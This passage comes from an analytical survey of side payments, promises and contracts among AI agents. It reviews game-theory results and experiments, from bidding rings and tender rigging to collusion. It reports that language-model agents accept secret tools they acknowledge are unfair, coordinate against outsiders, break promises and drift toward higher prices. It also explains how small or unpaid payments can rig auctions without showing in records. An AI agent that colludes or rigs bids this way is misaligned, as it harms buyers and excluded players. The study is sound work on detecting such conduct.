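The condition on $\sigma$ is important because cautious promises don't protect players when the starting equilibrium leaves them indifferent between actions. In one of the paper's games, both players get 5 in equilibrium, but each is indifferent between its equilibrium action and another one. Player 1 can break that tie with an arbitrarily small promise and then vote to stop, which leaves player 1 with at least 9 and player 2 with 2.

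The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but agents might not reach it. In the worked example, possible divisions include (4, 3), (3, 4) and (6, 1), and the two players disagree about which is best. In another equilibrium, nobody promises anything, everyone votes to stop and both players play A. A player who expects the others to vote to stop cannot keep the process going alone.

Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not guarantee convergence. They suggest that players agree in advance how to divide the gain, for instance equally, and note that their proofs give explicit instructions players could follow. They also cite evidence that people tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their incentives align. This evidence is reasonable support for human players, but experiments are needed to find out whether language-model agents would behave the same way.

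The cap also has to cover every promise the players make. Otherwise, an agent could evade it by promising $1 a round inside the protocol and $2,000 in a private message. Jackson and Wilkie raise a similar problem with signed contracts, which a player can undo by making a further offer to the same counterparty. They suggest that agreements could rule out any other contract between the parties, although someone would still have to detect violations.

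### Steering others with a promise that never comes due

The promiser can also be someone outside the game. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an interested party who cannot change the rules or force the players' choices, but whom the players trust to pay. In their example, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast one to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. Sharing a provider halves the payoff.

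| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The outsider wants the two agents to use different providers. It promises to pay 10 to agent 1 if both choose fast, and 10 to agent 2 if both choose slow.

| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

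Fast is now dominant for agent 1 and slow is dominant for agent 2, so they end up in the top right cell. The outsider has promised no payment for that outcome, so it steers both agents without paying anything.

Monderer and Tennenholtz give a formula for the price of steering players to a chosen outcome $z$ in a finite game where everyone has at least two actions:

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i} \big( U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \big).$$

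When the players comply, the outsider has to pay each of them the most that player could gain by abandoning $z$ while the others stick to it. Its other promises apply to outcomes that will not occur, so they can be as large as necessary without costing anything. Steering is therefore free exactly when $z$ is already a Nash equilibrium. An outsider could hold the drivers in Chicken to their efficient outcome without spending anything. In the original glossary game, getting both agents to share would cost 2, because each would gain 1 by holding back.

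An outsider's promises can change which agent gets the better outcome even if the outsider never pays. The agents choosing providers had two equilibria, and agent 2 preferred the one that gave it a payoff of 6. The outsider's promises led to the other, in which agent 1 got the fast provider. If agent 2's owner had not agreed to the outsider's offer, the offer could count as purchased influence even if no transfer settled. Similarly, a promise to pay a voter only if its vote is pivotal can change the vote without any payment coming due.

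Payment records would miss such an offer even though it succeeds, just as they miss a bribe that is refused. A reviewer would need to know both what was promised and what the agents would have done without the promise.

The method assumes that the outsider can observe what the players do and that the players believe it will pay. They may be hard to convince, because a promise that works never comes due, so they never see whether the outsider had the money. Locking the money in a blockchain program would make the promise more credible, but it would also leave a record, even if the outsider later got the full amount back.

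### Agents that do not know each other's payoffs

In all these examples, the agent making a promise can see the whole payoff table. In practice, A would rarely know what B's alternatives were worth to B.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that an outside payer can learn agents' preferences by varying its payments for each action and watching how the agents respond. The agents are no-regret learners, algorithms whose average result over many rounds becomes about as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. With one learner, the payer tries to keep the learner's total reward as low as possible, which it does best by paying more for the actions the learner values less, until the learner is indifferent between them. The payer can then infer the learner's preferences from the payments. With several learners, the payer also sends them signals,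 and it then uses what it has learned to steer them to a chosen outcome.

This kind of influence is easier to detect than an unpaid promise. The payments needed to learn the other agent's preferences grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the payer has to spend money before it knows enough to steer that agent cheaply.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, let players work out payments among themselves from their own payoffs alone. Player $i$ promises player $j$ an amount $p_{i\to j}$, owed only if $j$ sticks to an agreed action. The arrangement has to satisfy two conditions. The payments that $j$ receives must cover what it could gain by deviating. And $i$ must not promise more than it could lose if $j$ deviated:

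$$p_{i\to j} \le U_i(a) - \min_{\hat a_j} U_i(\hat a_j, a_{-j}).$$

The right-hand side contains only $i$'s own payoffs. It is calculated for $j$'s most harmful deviation, because $i$ does not know which deviation $j$ would prefer. With more than two players, the same limit applies to $i$'s combined payments to any group of the others.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player gains 0.4 by defecting against a cooperator, so promises of 0.4 each are just enough to offset that gain. The most worth promising is 0.6, because a cooperator loses that much when the other defects. A player who knows only its own payoffs might promise the full 0.6, which is more than necessary.

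Liu and colleagues also show that agents can learn such payments. Their result covers games made up of separate pairwise interactions, in which a player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from each neighbour. In every round, each player tries an action, pays its neighbours according to how much worse they could have treated it, and shifts towards actions that earned more, counting the payments it received. The payments make each player's rewards reflect its effect on the others. At some point the players come close to satisfying both conditions, with an expected error that shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/6}$ after $T$ rounds. This is slow, since halving the error bound takes 64 times as many rounds. The players may also end up at a point where no small change raises their combined payoff, though a larger change might.

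The two conditions do not rule out that a player might profit by both withdrawing its promise to pay and changing its own action. Liu and colleagues prove that in at least one two-player game, no payments of this kind can make the best outcome a full equilibrium. A mediator that can bind each player to a payment and an action together can make the best outcome an equilibrium in any finite game. However, the agents then need an enforcer that they all accept.

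### Public and secret payments in repeated dealings

Agents that meet repeatedly can enforce an arrangement by treating each other differently later, but whether this works depends on who sees the payments. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) gives an example similar to the tender. Each period, a firm buys up to 10 units from two suppliers, and each unit is worth $1 to the firm. The suppliers have no costs, and either could provide all 10 units. If there were only one period, competition between the suppliers would leave the firm with the full $10.

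Suppose the three have settled on a different split, in which the firm keeps $4 and each supplier gets $3. The firm might leave one supplier out and share the $10 with the other. To prevent this, the three agree on a punishment that depends on how the firm and the remaining supplier divide the money. If the firm takes $4 or more, the suppliers go back to competing and earn nothing from then on. If it takes less, all three carry on as before.

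Ali and Liu give the current period a weight of 1/3 and all later periods together a weight of 2/3. If the firm takes at least $4, the supplier that joined it gets at most $6 now and nothing later. That is a weighted average of at most $2, which is worse than $3. If the firm takes less than $4, it loses money today and gains nothing afterwards. Either way, one of the two has a reason to refuse, so the split holds.

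That punishment works only if the excluded supplier can see who paid whom. If the payment is secret, everyone still sees that the firm and one supplier have broken away, but the punishment can no longer depend on how they divided the money. If every breakaway leads back to competition, the firm can give its partner the whole $10 now and collect $10 in every later period. The partner then averages about $3.33 instead of $3, and the firm about $6.67 instead of $4. Both gain, so they will abandon the old split. Ali and Liu prove that no other punishment based on public information can prevent this.

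In general, when payments are public and players are sufficiently patient, almost any division can be sustained as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. But a group that can pay its members secretly behaves like a single player, and no arrangement can give it less than the total it could guarantee by acting together.

Secrecy helps the buyer in this example because it breaks up an arrangement that keeps money with the suppliers. Ali and Liu find a similar effect in labour markets. Public wages help workers keep pay high when workers are plentiful, and help firms keep pay low when workers are scarce. A public ledger could likewise help A, B and C police a pact against the firm, if they could tell which addresses belonged to whom. A log that only a reviewer can read would not give them that information.

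## How language-model agents respond to gifts, offers and contracts

Agents in game-theoretic models take any payment that leaves them better off. Language models are less predictable, and some refuse money even when the giver wants nothing in return.

### A gift with no conditions

In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues offered eleven agents a prepaid credit card with $5 on it. In the prompt, they called the card a thank-you gift, gave its number and a billing address, and told the agent to spend the money online however it wanted. Seven agents refused, one deliberated without reaching a decision, and three gave the money to charity.

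Most refusals were about the card. GPT-5.1, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, treated the message as a security incident and advised the researchers to freeze the card. MiniMax 2.5 decided the card was stolen or fake and accused the researchers of fraud. Claude, running as a browser extension, cited a rule against entering card numbers into web forms even with permission, but offered to help with the rest of the checkout. Two other Claude agents objected to the gift itself. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, replied that it had no personal desires and could not own anything. It had also found a draft of the paper in its working folder and guessed the offer was a test.

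Few of these reasons would apply in the tender. A panel agent with its own wallet can receive $50 in USDC without handling anyone's card details. The money can also arrive without the agent's agreement, so the agent would have to send it back to refuse it.

ChatGPT's browser agent made two of the donations. In one run, it could access stored memories about the account's owner, a security researcher, and gave the $5 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, because this suited the owner's field. With memory switched off, it chose Médecins Sans Frontières. The third donor, GPT-5.3 in Codex, picked the Wikimedia Foundation and then asked the researchers to complete the checkout.

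Cesarano and colleagues conclude that stored memories influenced the agent's choice of charity. The agent's own explanation supports this, but a second run might have produced a different choice anyway. They wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference. They tried each setup once, and the model, the software around it and the amount of human help varied between setups. The results show that some agents will spend a gift, but we can't use them to estimate a refusal rate for any model. They are also little evidence about bribery, since nobody asked the agents for a favour.

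### A secret advantage over other players

An agent that refuses cash may still accept help with its task. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested this in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and say what the cards are, and only the next player may challenge that statement. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a shared river, and can freeze a neighbour for five steps.

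The researchers offered agents a tool to share with one other player, either a private message channel or a secret strategy hint. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to everyone else, and agents could refuse without penalty. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed. The offer was not a side payment between agents, because the researchers supplied the tools. But once two players shared a tool, they could trade favours, such as letting each other's bluffs pass.

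Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging in their explanations that the tools were unfair. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every standard offer.

Those refusals changed when the offer used neutral wording that didn't mention the unfairness. Qwen2.5-72B then accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90%, while Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49%. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern.

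The neutral wording also removed information, so these models may have accepted because they didn't realise that the tool would hurt anyone. The firm running the tender is still at risk, because the briber chooses the wording, and Agent A would describe its $50 as payment for a document check.

It is also unclear whether fairness explains the original refusals. Zeng and Rudzicz offered similar tools that were openly available to every player on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted these, which suggests that it had refused the original tools because they were unfair. Claude refused them all, even though it always accepted the neutrally worded secret channel.

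Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points made no difference to the eight models with publicly available weights. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hint and 68% for the channel. An owner's instructions can therefore make an agent more likely to accept such offers, but most of these models accepted them without that instruction.

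A partner's refusal was sometimes a better safeguard. GPT-4.1 accepted every hint but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's hint offers led to a working alliance. In the tender, a bribe to one panel member might similarly fail if it needed help from a second member that was a different model or had different instructions.

Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games with four small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to see what happened to the other players. Partners coordinated against the others, which created lasting score gaps and made rewards less equal. In Liar's Bar, partners received a hint not to challenge each other, so the harm in that condition came partly from agents following instructions. The games with a message channel are better evidence of collusion because the agents had to work out their own plans.

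### Contracts that every player signs

Binding contracts give payments a better chance of helping everyone. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of getting language models to cooperate. It used four games in which each player does better by being selfish but the group does better if everyone cooperates. Six models played in every combination, each told to maximise its own points.

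In the contract version, each player proposes a payment for every action. A positive number means that a player who takes the action receives that many points from the others, and a negative number means that the player pays them. The players then vote for as many proposals as they like, and the one with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. The winning contract takes effect only if every player signs it, which prevents the one-sided promises that undermined cooperation in Jackson and Wilkie's theory.

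One of the games is the same prisoner's dilemma as the glossary example, with 2 added to every payoff.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under a sample contract in the prompts, a player receives 5 from the other player for cooperating and pays the other player 8 for defecting. If both players do the same thing, the payments cancel. If A cooperates and B defects, B owes A 5 for A's cooperation and 8 for B's defection, a total of 13.

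| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 13, −10 |
| **A defects** | −10, 13 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now strictly dominant, and the transfers cancel out when both players cooperate. The contract is much stronger than it needs to be, because any reward and penalty that add up to more than 1 would work, as with the glossaries. A competing sample contract would give both players even more reason to defect, because it takes 6 points from a player for cooperating and gives 11 for defecting.

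Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with repetition, reputation and mediation. Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember what happened. Under reputation, partners change but can see one another's past actions, and a more detailed version includes the history of past partners. Under mediation, players can let a mediator choose for them, and its choice depends on how many players delegate to it. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which better-performing models gradually replace the others.

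| Method | Equal mix of models | After better models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, detailed | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, basic | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best in the mixed population, largely because GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to use the mediator. Once stronger models took over, contracts lost their advantage. Payments are therefore useful when some agents are weak, but capable agents can do about as well without them if they can delegate or expect to meet again.

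The models were fairly good at drafting contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did, and in a three-player public goods game the figure was 94%. They had more trouble with a trust game, in which the two players have different roles and so need different incentives. Since the players vote on the proposals, one good proposal is often enough.

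Individual players can lose heavily even when the average score is high. In the public goods game, each player gets 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. With contracts, players averaged 1.44. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than it would have received if nobody had contributed, while the small Qwen model averaged 1.78. A player can average more than 1.5 only at another player's expense. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to the models that still defect. Claude's result is very uncertain because each combination of models played only three times, but it suggests that owners can't be sure of gaining when their agents sign contracts.

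### Contracts that agents negotiate in conversation

CoopEval's contracts contain only one number for each action. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let agents bargain over more detailed terms. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each move uses up a chip of the matching colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player scores nothing unless it reaches the goal, which earns it 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left.

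Without a contract, players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing enforced these promises. On average they broke 32% of them, either deliberately or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

The most successful contract listed the squares that each player would pay for, and software made the payments automatically. It raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's barely changed. This is better than just moving points from one player to the other, but it gives the stronger player little reason to sign.

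Agreements in ordinary language were less successful, even though another model enforced them. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 46% of games with these agreements, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the automatic one. The ordinary-language agreements covered about as many squares as the automatic contracts, but neither kind covered quite enough for both players to finish without trading. Players with an ordinary-language agreement were more likely to turn down trades because they thought the agreement already met their needs.

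In a third kind of contract, the closest to a side payment, players could promise each other up to 20 points for reaching the goal. On boards where one player needed help, 39% of these contracts gave points to only one side. The stronger player gained most by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which brought it a net 7.4 points on average. By contrast, contracts that specified squares gave both players the same number about half the time. A weak counterparty may be easier to exploit when the terms are in money.

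Wyse and colleagues matched each model only against a copy of itself, and most models played each board once per contract. A and B have different owners and may run on different models, so CoopEval's mixed matches are more relevant to the tender in that respect.

### Work that a contract cannot check

Suppose A hires B to translate two languages, and the contract can verify that the files arrived but not how carefully B checked the terminology. B can get the full payment for careless work. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that gaps like this put a limit on what contracts can achieve. They define the loss under a set of rules $M$ as

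$$\Delta(M) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[W^*(\omega) - \overline{W}^{SI}(M,\omega)\big].$$

Here $\omega$ is the situation the agents turn out to be in, and $W^*$ is the highest total payoff available in it. $\overline{W}^{SI}$ is the highest total that self-interested agents can reach in equilibrium under the rules. The loss is the average difference between the two.

Huang and colleagues prove that this loss is always positive if the rules cannot distinguish between some situations that call for different actions. More precisely, they assume that, with positive probability, none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium under the rules. The theorem follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the main question is how often the assumption holds. They acknowledge that it fails if a contract can cover everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. Their result therefore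 doesn't contradict CoopEval, where the contract can depend on every action. Baltaji and Varshney leave out the assumption when they cite the result as showing that contracts involve a strictly positive loss.

Huang and colleagues added hidden effort to two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt (a game in which cooperating benefits a player only if the other player also cooperates). Each player chose an action and a level of effort, but the contract's terms could depend only on the action. With enforced contracts, agents told to be selfish chose the cooperative action 82% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 98% in the stag hunt. But they scored only 40% and 32% on a measure of total welfare, because they often cooperated with low effort. Agents told to maximise the group's total scored close to 100% in both games, with or without a contract.

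The table of results also includes agents given neither instruction, and their scores appear to weaken the case against contracts. Contracts failed mainly with agents that had been told to be selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, agents given neither instruction scored 9% without a contract, 87% with an enforced contract and 89% with an agreement that nobody enforced. The act of agreeing therefore seems to have influenced them more than the threat of a penalty.

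However, many business agents will have instructions like that. Wyse and colleagues argue that an agent should put its owner's interests first when it spends the owner's money. A's owner might object if A gave up profit to help B. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* argues that prompts for prosocial behaviour help only if model providers and users choose to use them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones.

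In their fishing game, agents shared a pond and could agree to limit their catch. When the fish stock grew back at a known rate, a contract could in principle have specified the ideal catch, but the agents set the limits too low. They renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which an enforced contract was clearly inefficient. As a result, enforced contracts produced a smaller total catch than no contract, while unenforced agreements produced a larger one. Automatic enforcement therefore helps only if the terms are good or the agents are willing to revise them.

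### Bargaining over real goods

Games played for points may not show much about how agents bargain with their owners' money. The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and told an agent in advance what to buy or sell and at what price. The agents then negotiated without human involvement.

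Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Comparing sales of the same items, Anthropic estimated that Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one copy of the market, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38 in another.

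People barely noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

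However, only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, so nobody lost money by having Haiku as their agent. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered. The agents chose which deals to make, so if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the price estimates may overstate how much better it was at haggling.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) measured how much of the possible gain from trade the players captured, which Project Deal did not. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. GPT-4o and human players captured 54% to 69% of the best possible total, compared with 42% to 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 74% to 80% for simpler agents that used Bayesian statistics. These language models are now old, but the result shows that agents can complete many trades and still miss much of the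 available benefit.

A supply-chain experiment suggests that weaker models may also divide larger gains less evenly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tripled the profit margin for a buyer and a supplier to divide. The agents found efficient deals about as well as before. The buyer's share stayed fairly stable with OpenAI's flagship model but grew with two smaller models. If B's owner uses a cheap model to sell translations, that choice may therefore cost more on larger jobs.

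### Who is outside the agreement

The agents involved had to consent to both the successful contracts and the harmful alliances. Whether an agreement harms outsiders depends on what it pays the agents to do. Suppose A and B are the only bidders in the tender, the job would cost either of them $600, and each can bid $900 or $1,000. The lower bid wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. The table shows their expected profits in dollars.

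| | B bids $1,000 | B bids $900 |
|---|---|---|
| **A bids $1,000** | 200, 200 | 0, 300 |
| **A bids $900** | 300, 0 | 150, 150 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which "cooperating" means keeping the price high. A contract that pays each agent $100 for bidding $1,000 and charges it $100 for bidding $900 makes the high bid strictly dominant. Each agent's expected profit rises from $150 to $200, and their combined gain comes entirely from the firm, which pays $100 more. When A and B share glossaries instead, they save $200 between them at nobody's expense.

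The two high bids would get a perfect score on CoopEval's scale because it counts only the players' payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use the same methods to collude. Prosocial instructions like those Huang and colleagues tested wouldn't help if A and B took "the group" to mean only themselves.

An agreement can also benefit players who never signed it. In CoopEval's public goods game, a contribution costs 1 point and gives every player 0.5. If two of the three players agreed to contribute, they would break even and the third would gain 1 point by free riding.

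The secret tools had the opposite effect because partners could use them against the remaining players. Secrecy made this worse, since those players didn't know about the alliance and couldn't respond to it. But the tools experiment also differed from the contract experiments in its games, its models and the number of players left out, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from secrecy. Researchers could find out by using the same game and contract and changing only whether outsiders can see the agreement.

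## Paying rival bidders to stand down in auctions

A and B could keep the price of a tender at $1,000 by signing a contract, but A could also act alone and pay B to stand down. How much A has to pay depends on how the auction sets the price.

In a sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. In a tender, the bidders are sellers, so the lowest quote wins, and the winner receives either its own quote (first-price) or the second-lowest quote (second-price).

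Suppose the firm will pay at most $1,000, A and B are the only bidders, and the job would cost A $600 and B $800. Under the second-price rule, both can safely quote their true costs, because a bidder's quote affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid. A wins and receives $800, the amount B quoted. Under the first-price rule, A quotes about $800, since B would lose money by quoting less. Either way, the firm pays about $800, A earns about $200 and B earns nothing.

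### Why bidding rings need money

If B quoted $1,000, A could earn up to $400. The extra $200 would come from the firm, and B would get none of it unless A shared. A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete and share the gain, usually by paying the members who stand down. Under the first-price rule, B also has a reason to cheat, because once A quotes $1,000, B can quote $999 and earn $199.

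A ring can take turns instead of paying, but then B has to trust A to stand down next time, and there may not be a next time. Taking turns is also wasteful, because B would spend $800 on a job that A could do for $600. *Bidding Rings* (Preston McAfee and John McMillan, 1992) compares rings that can move money with rings that can't. In the model, a ring without side payments can do no better than have its members submit identical bids, so the winner is picked by chance. A ring with side payments can hold its own auction first, send the strongest member to the real one and pay the others.

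### Paying an agent that learns

Human bidding rings have to negotiate. Kolumbus and colleagues studied whether learning algorithms could reach the same outcome without negotiating. They had online advertising in mind, where automated bidders may take part in thousands or millions of auctions an hour.

Their model has two stages. First, each owner sets a payment policy, which fixes what its agent will pay every other agent for each possible combination of bids. The agents then bid against one another for many rounds under those policies. Each owner cares about its long-run average payoff.

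The agents are no-regret learners, which in the long run do about as well as if they had always made the best single bid. They don't need to understand an offer to be influenced by it, because the payment works more like training than persuasion. An agent that receives money whenever it bids low learns that low bids pay well and makes more of them.

Kolumbus and colleagues call a game stable if no owner can gain by being the first to pay. They prove that neither kind of auction is stable.

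### A dollar is enough in a second-price auction

Suppose the firm runs the same second-price tender every day. A's owner could adopt the following policy:

1. If A quotes its true cost of $600 and B quotes $1,000, A pays B $1.
2. If A quotes anything other than $600, A pays B $2,000.

The second rule looks strange because it punishes A's own agent. Any quote except $600 would cost A more than the job could earn, so A's agent learns to quote $600 every time. B can't beat that without losing money. A losing quote of $1,000 earns B a dollar, and any other losing quote earns it nothing, so B's agent learns to quote $1,000.

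A then wins every tender and, under the second-price rule, receives B's quote of $1,000. A keeps $399, B gets $1, and the firm pays the most it was willing to pay. In an ordinary auction, where the bidders are buyers, the rival would bid zero and the seller would earn nothing beyond what it collected while the agents were still learning.

The payment can be tiny because the losing bid sets the price but doesn't affect the loser's own payoff. This fits Monderer and Tennenholtz's result that steering players to an existing equilibrium costs nothing. A quoting $600 and B quoting $1,000 is already an equilibrium of the second-price tender, so the dollar only has to make B choose $1,000 over other quotes that would leave it equally well off.

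The $2,000 penalty is never paid, like the promise of 20 in Chicken, but it protects the arrangement from counter-offers. If B's owner wanted to pay A's agent to quote more than $1,000 and let B win, it would first have to cover the $2,000 penalty. The same method works with more bidders, since A can divide its dollar among all of them.

Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this is an approximate equilibrium, in which no owner could gain more than about a dollar by changing its policy. Their theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria in which B gets more. Still, looking for large transfers can miss bid rigging, because here a $1 payment costs the firm $200.

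### Half the rival's margin in a first-price auction

A dollar isn't enough under the first-price rule. A receives its own quote, so it has to quote high to gain anything, and B can then undercut it. To prevent this, A would have to pay B the full $200 that B could earn by undercutting. That would leave A with $400 − $200 = $200, the same as without a payment.

A does better by paying less and accepting that B will sometimes compete. Suppose A's agent pays a sum $\eta$ whenever B's agent quotes $1,000. In the long run, A's average gain is

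$$v_1 - v_2 + \eta\left(\frac{v_2 - \eta}{v_1}\right),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the bidders' values, or what winning is worth to them before they pay for it. In the tender, these are the margins below the $1,000 limit, $400 for A and $200 for B. The gain is largest when $\eta = v_2/2$, so A should pay $100.

With $100 available for quoting $1,000, B never quotes below $900, because it would then earn less than $100 even if it won. A doesn't need to go below $900 either. But neither agent settles on a single quote. If A always asked for $1,000, B would undercut it, so A has to quote less often enough to make undercutting no better than taking the $100. If a bid is the discount a seller offers from $1,000, the chances that A's and B's bids are no more than $x$ are

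$$F_1(x) = \frac{\eta}{v_2 - x} \quad \text{and} \quad G_2(x) = \frac{v_1 - v_2 + \eta}{v_1 - x}.$$

At $x = 0$, these formulas show that A quotes $1,000 in 50% of the tenders and B in 75%. B wins about 18% of the tenders. The table shows the average results per round, first for an ordinary auction with values of 1 and 0.5 and a payment of 0.25, then for the tender.

| | Auction, no payments | Auction, with payments | Tender, no payments | Tender, with payments |
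|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's gain | 0.5 | 0.5625 | $200 | $225 |
| B's gain | 0 | 0.25 | $0 | $100 |
| Seller's revenue, or the firm's saving below $1,000 | 0.5 | 0.098 | $200 | $39 |
| Total | 1 | 0.910 | $400 | $364 |

The revenue is what remains of the total value after subtracting both bidders' gains and the waste when the wrong bidder wins:

$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.179 - 0.5625 - 0.25 \approx 0.098.$$

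The average price the firm pays rises from $800 to about $961. A and B together gain $125 of the extra $161, and the other $36 is wasted because B sometimes does the job at a cost of $800 when A could have done it for $600. These values are close to the worst case for waste, which Kolumbus and colleagues put at about 9% of the total. In simulations of 100,000 auctions with the same values, learning algorithms bid much as the formulas predict.

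So far, only A's owner has paid. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that when both owners choose policies, in any equilibrium A gains at least as much as in the table, B gains something, and the seller receives less than it would without payments. They don't calculate such an equilibrium, so the 0.098 describes A's best policy when B's owner pays nothing.

A third bidder makes the deal much less attractive. Suppose C, which could do the job for $880, joins the tender and receives no payment. A can't charge more than $880 without losing to C, so A now pays B to quote $880 instead of $1,000. By Kolumbus and colleagues' formula for three or more bidders, A's best payment falls from $100 to $40, and its gain per tender falls from $25 to less than $6. Under the first-price rule, one competitor outside the ring can therefore protect the firm fairly well, even if it knows nothing about the payments.

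### Where else payments pay, and what the proofs assume

Owners can also gain from side payments outside auctions. In a prisoner's dilemma, an owner can gain by paying the other agent to cooperate while its own agent defects, much as in Jackson and Wilkie's shared-good example. In one asymmetric game that Kolumbus and colleagues analyse, the players' payoffs then total 2 if player 1 pays but only 1 if player 2 does.

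For finite games in general, Kolumbus and colleagues work out when owner $i$ can profit by steering the other agents from their current play $x$ to another outcome $y$. The condition is

$$w(y) - w(x) > \sum_{j \neq i} R_j(x, y).$$

Here $w$ is the players' total payoff, and $R_j$ is how much more agent $j$ could get by making its best reply to $y$ than it gets now. The total must rise by more than the payer has to give everyone else to keep them at $y$. Buying B off completely in the first-price tender just fails this test, because the bidders' total rises by $200, the same amount B could gain by undercutting.

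With two players, either can cancel the other's payments, as in Jackson and Wilkie's two-player games, so every equilibrium with payments leaves both owners at least as well off as they were without payments. With three players, this protection disappears because C can't cancel a payment between A and B. The firm running the tender has no such protection in either case, because it isn't one of the players.

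These results assume that payment policies stay fixed long enough for the agents to learn, and that owners know what winning is worth to everyone. The first-price results also require algorithms that mostly choose whichever bids have done best so far. Kolumbus and colleagues leave open how owners would reach an equilibrium, and they don't model penalties under competition law.

In real tenders, the assumption that values are known is probably the weakest. If A doesn't know B's costs, it may offer too little to change B's bids or pay more than it needs to. A standing offer to pay anyone who stands down might also attract bidders who never intended to do the work. Payments between trading programs already occur, though. Kolumbus and colleagues point to blockchain markets, where bots pay to have their transactions processed ahead of others, sometimes as part of strategies that would be illegal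 in traditional markets.

### Language models that agree on prices

A language-model agent can respond to an offer without thousands of rounds of learning, and it can propose a bidding ring itself. Most experiments have tested whether agents will agree on prices when they can talk but can't pay each other.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers over 30 rounds. In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In the sessions below, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and sellers who were allowed to talk could send one message to all the other sellers each round.

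| Condition | Mean trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
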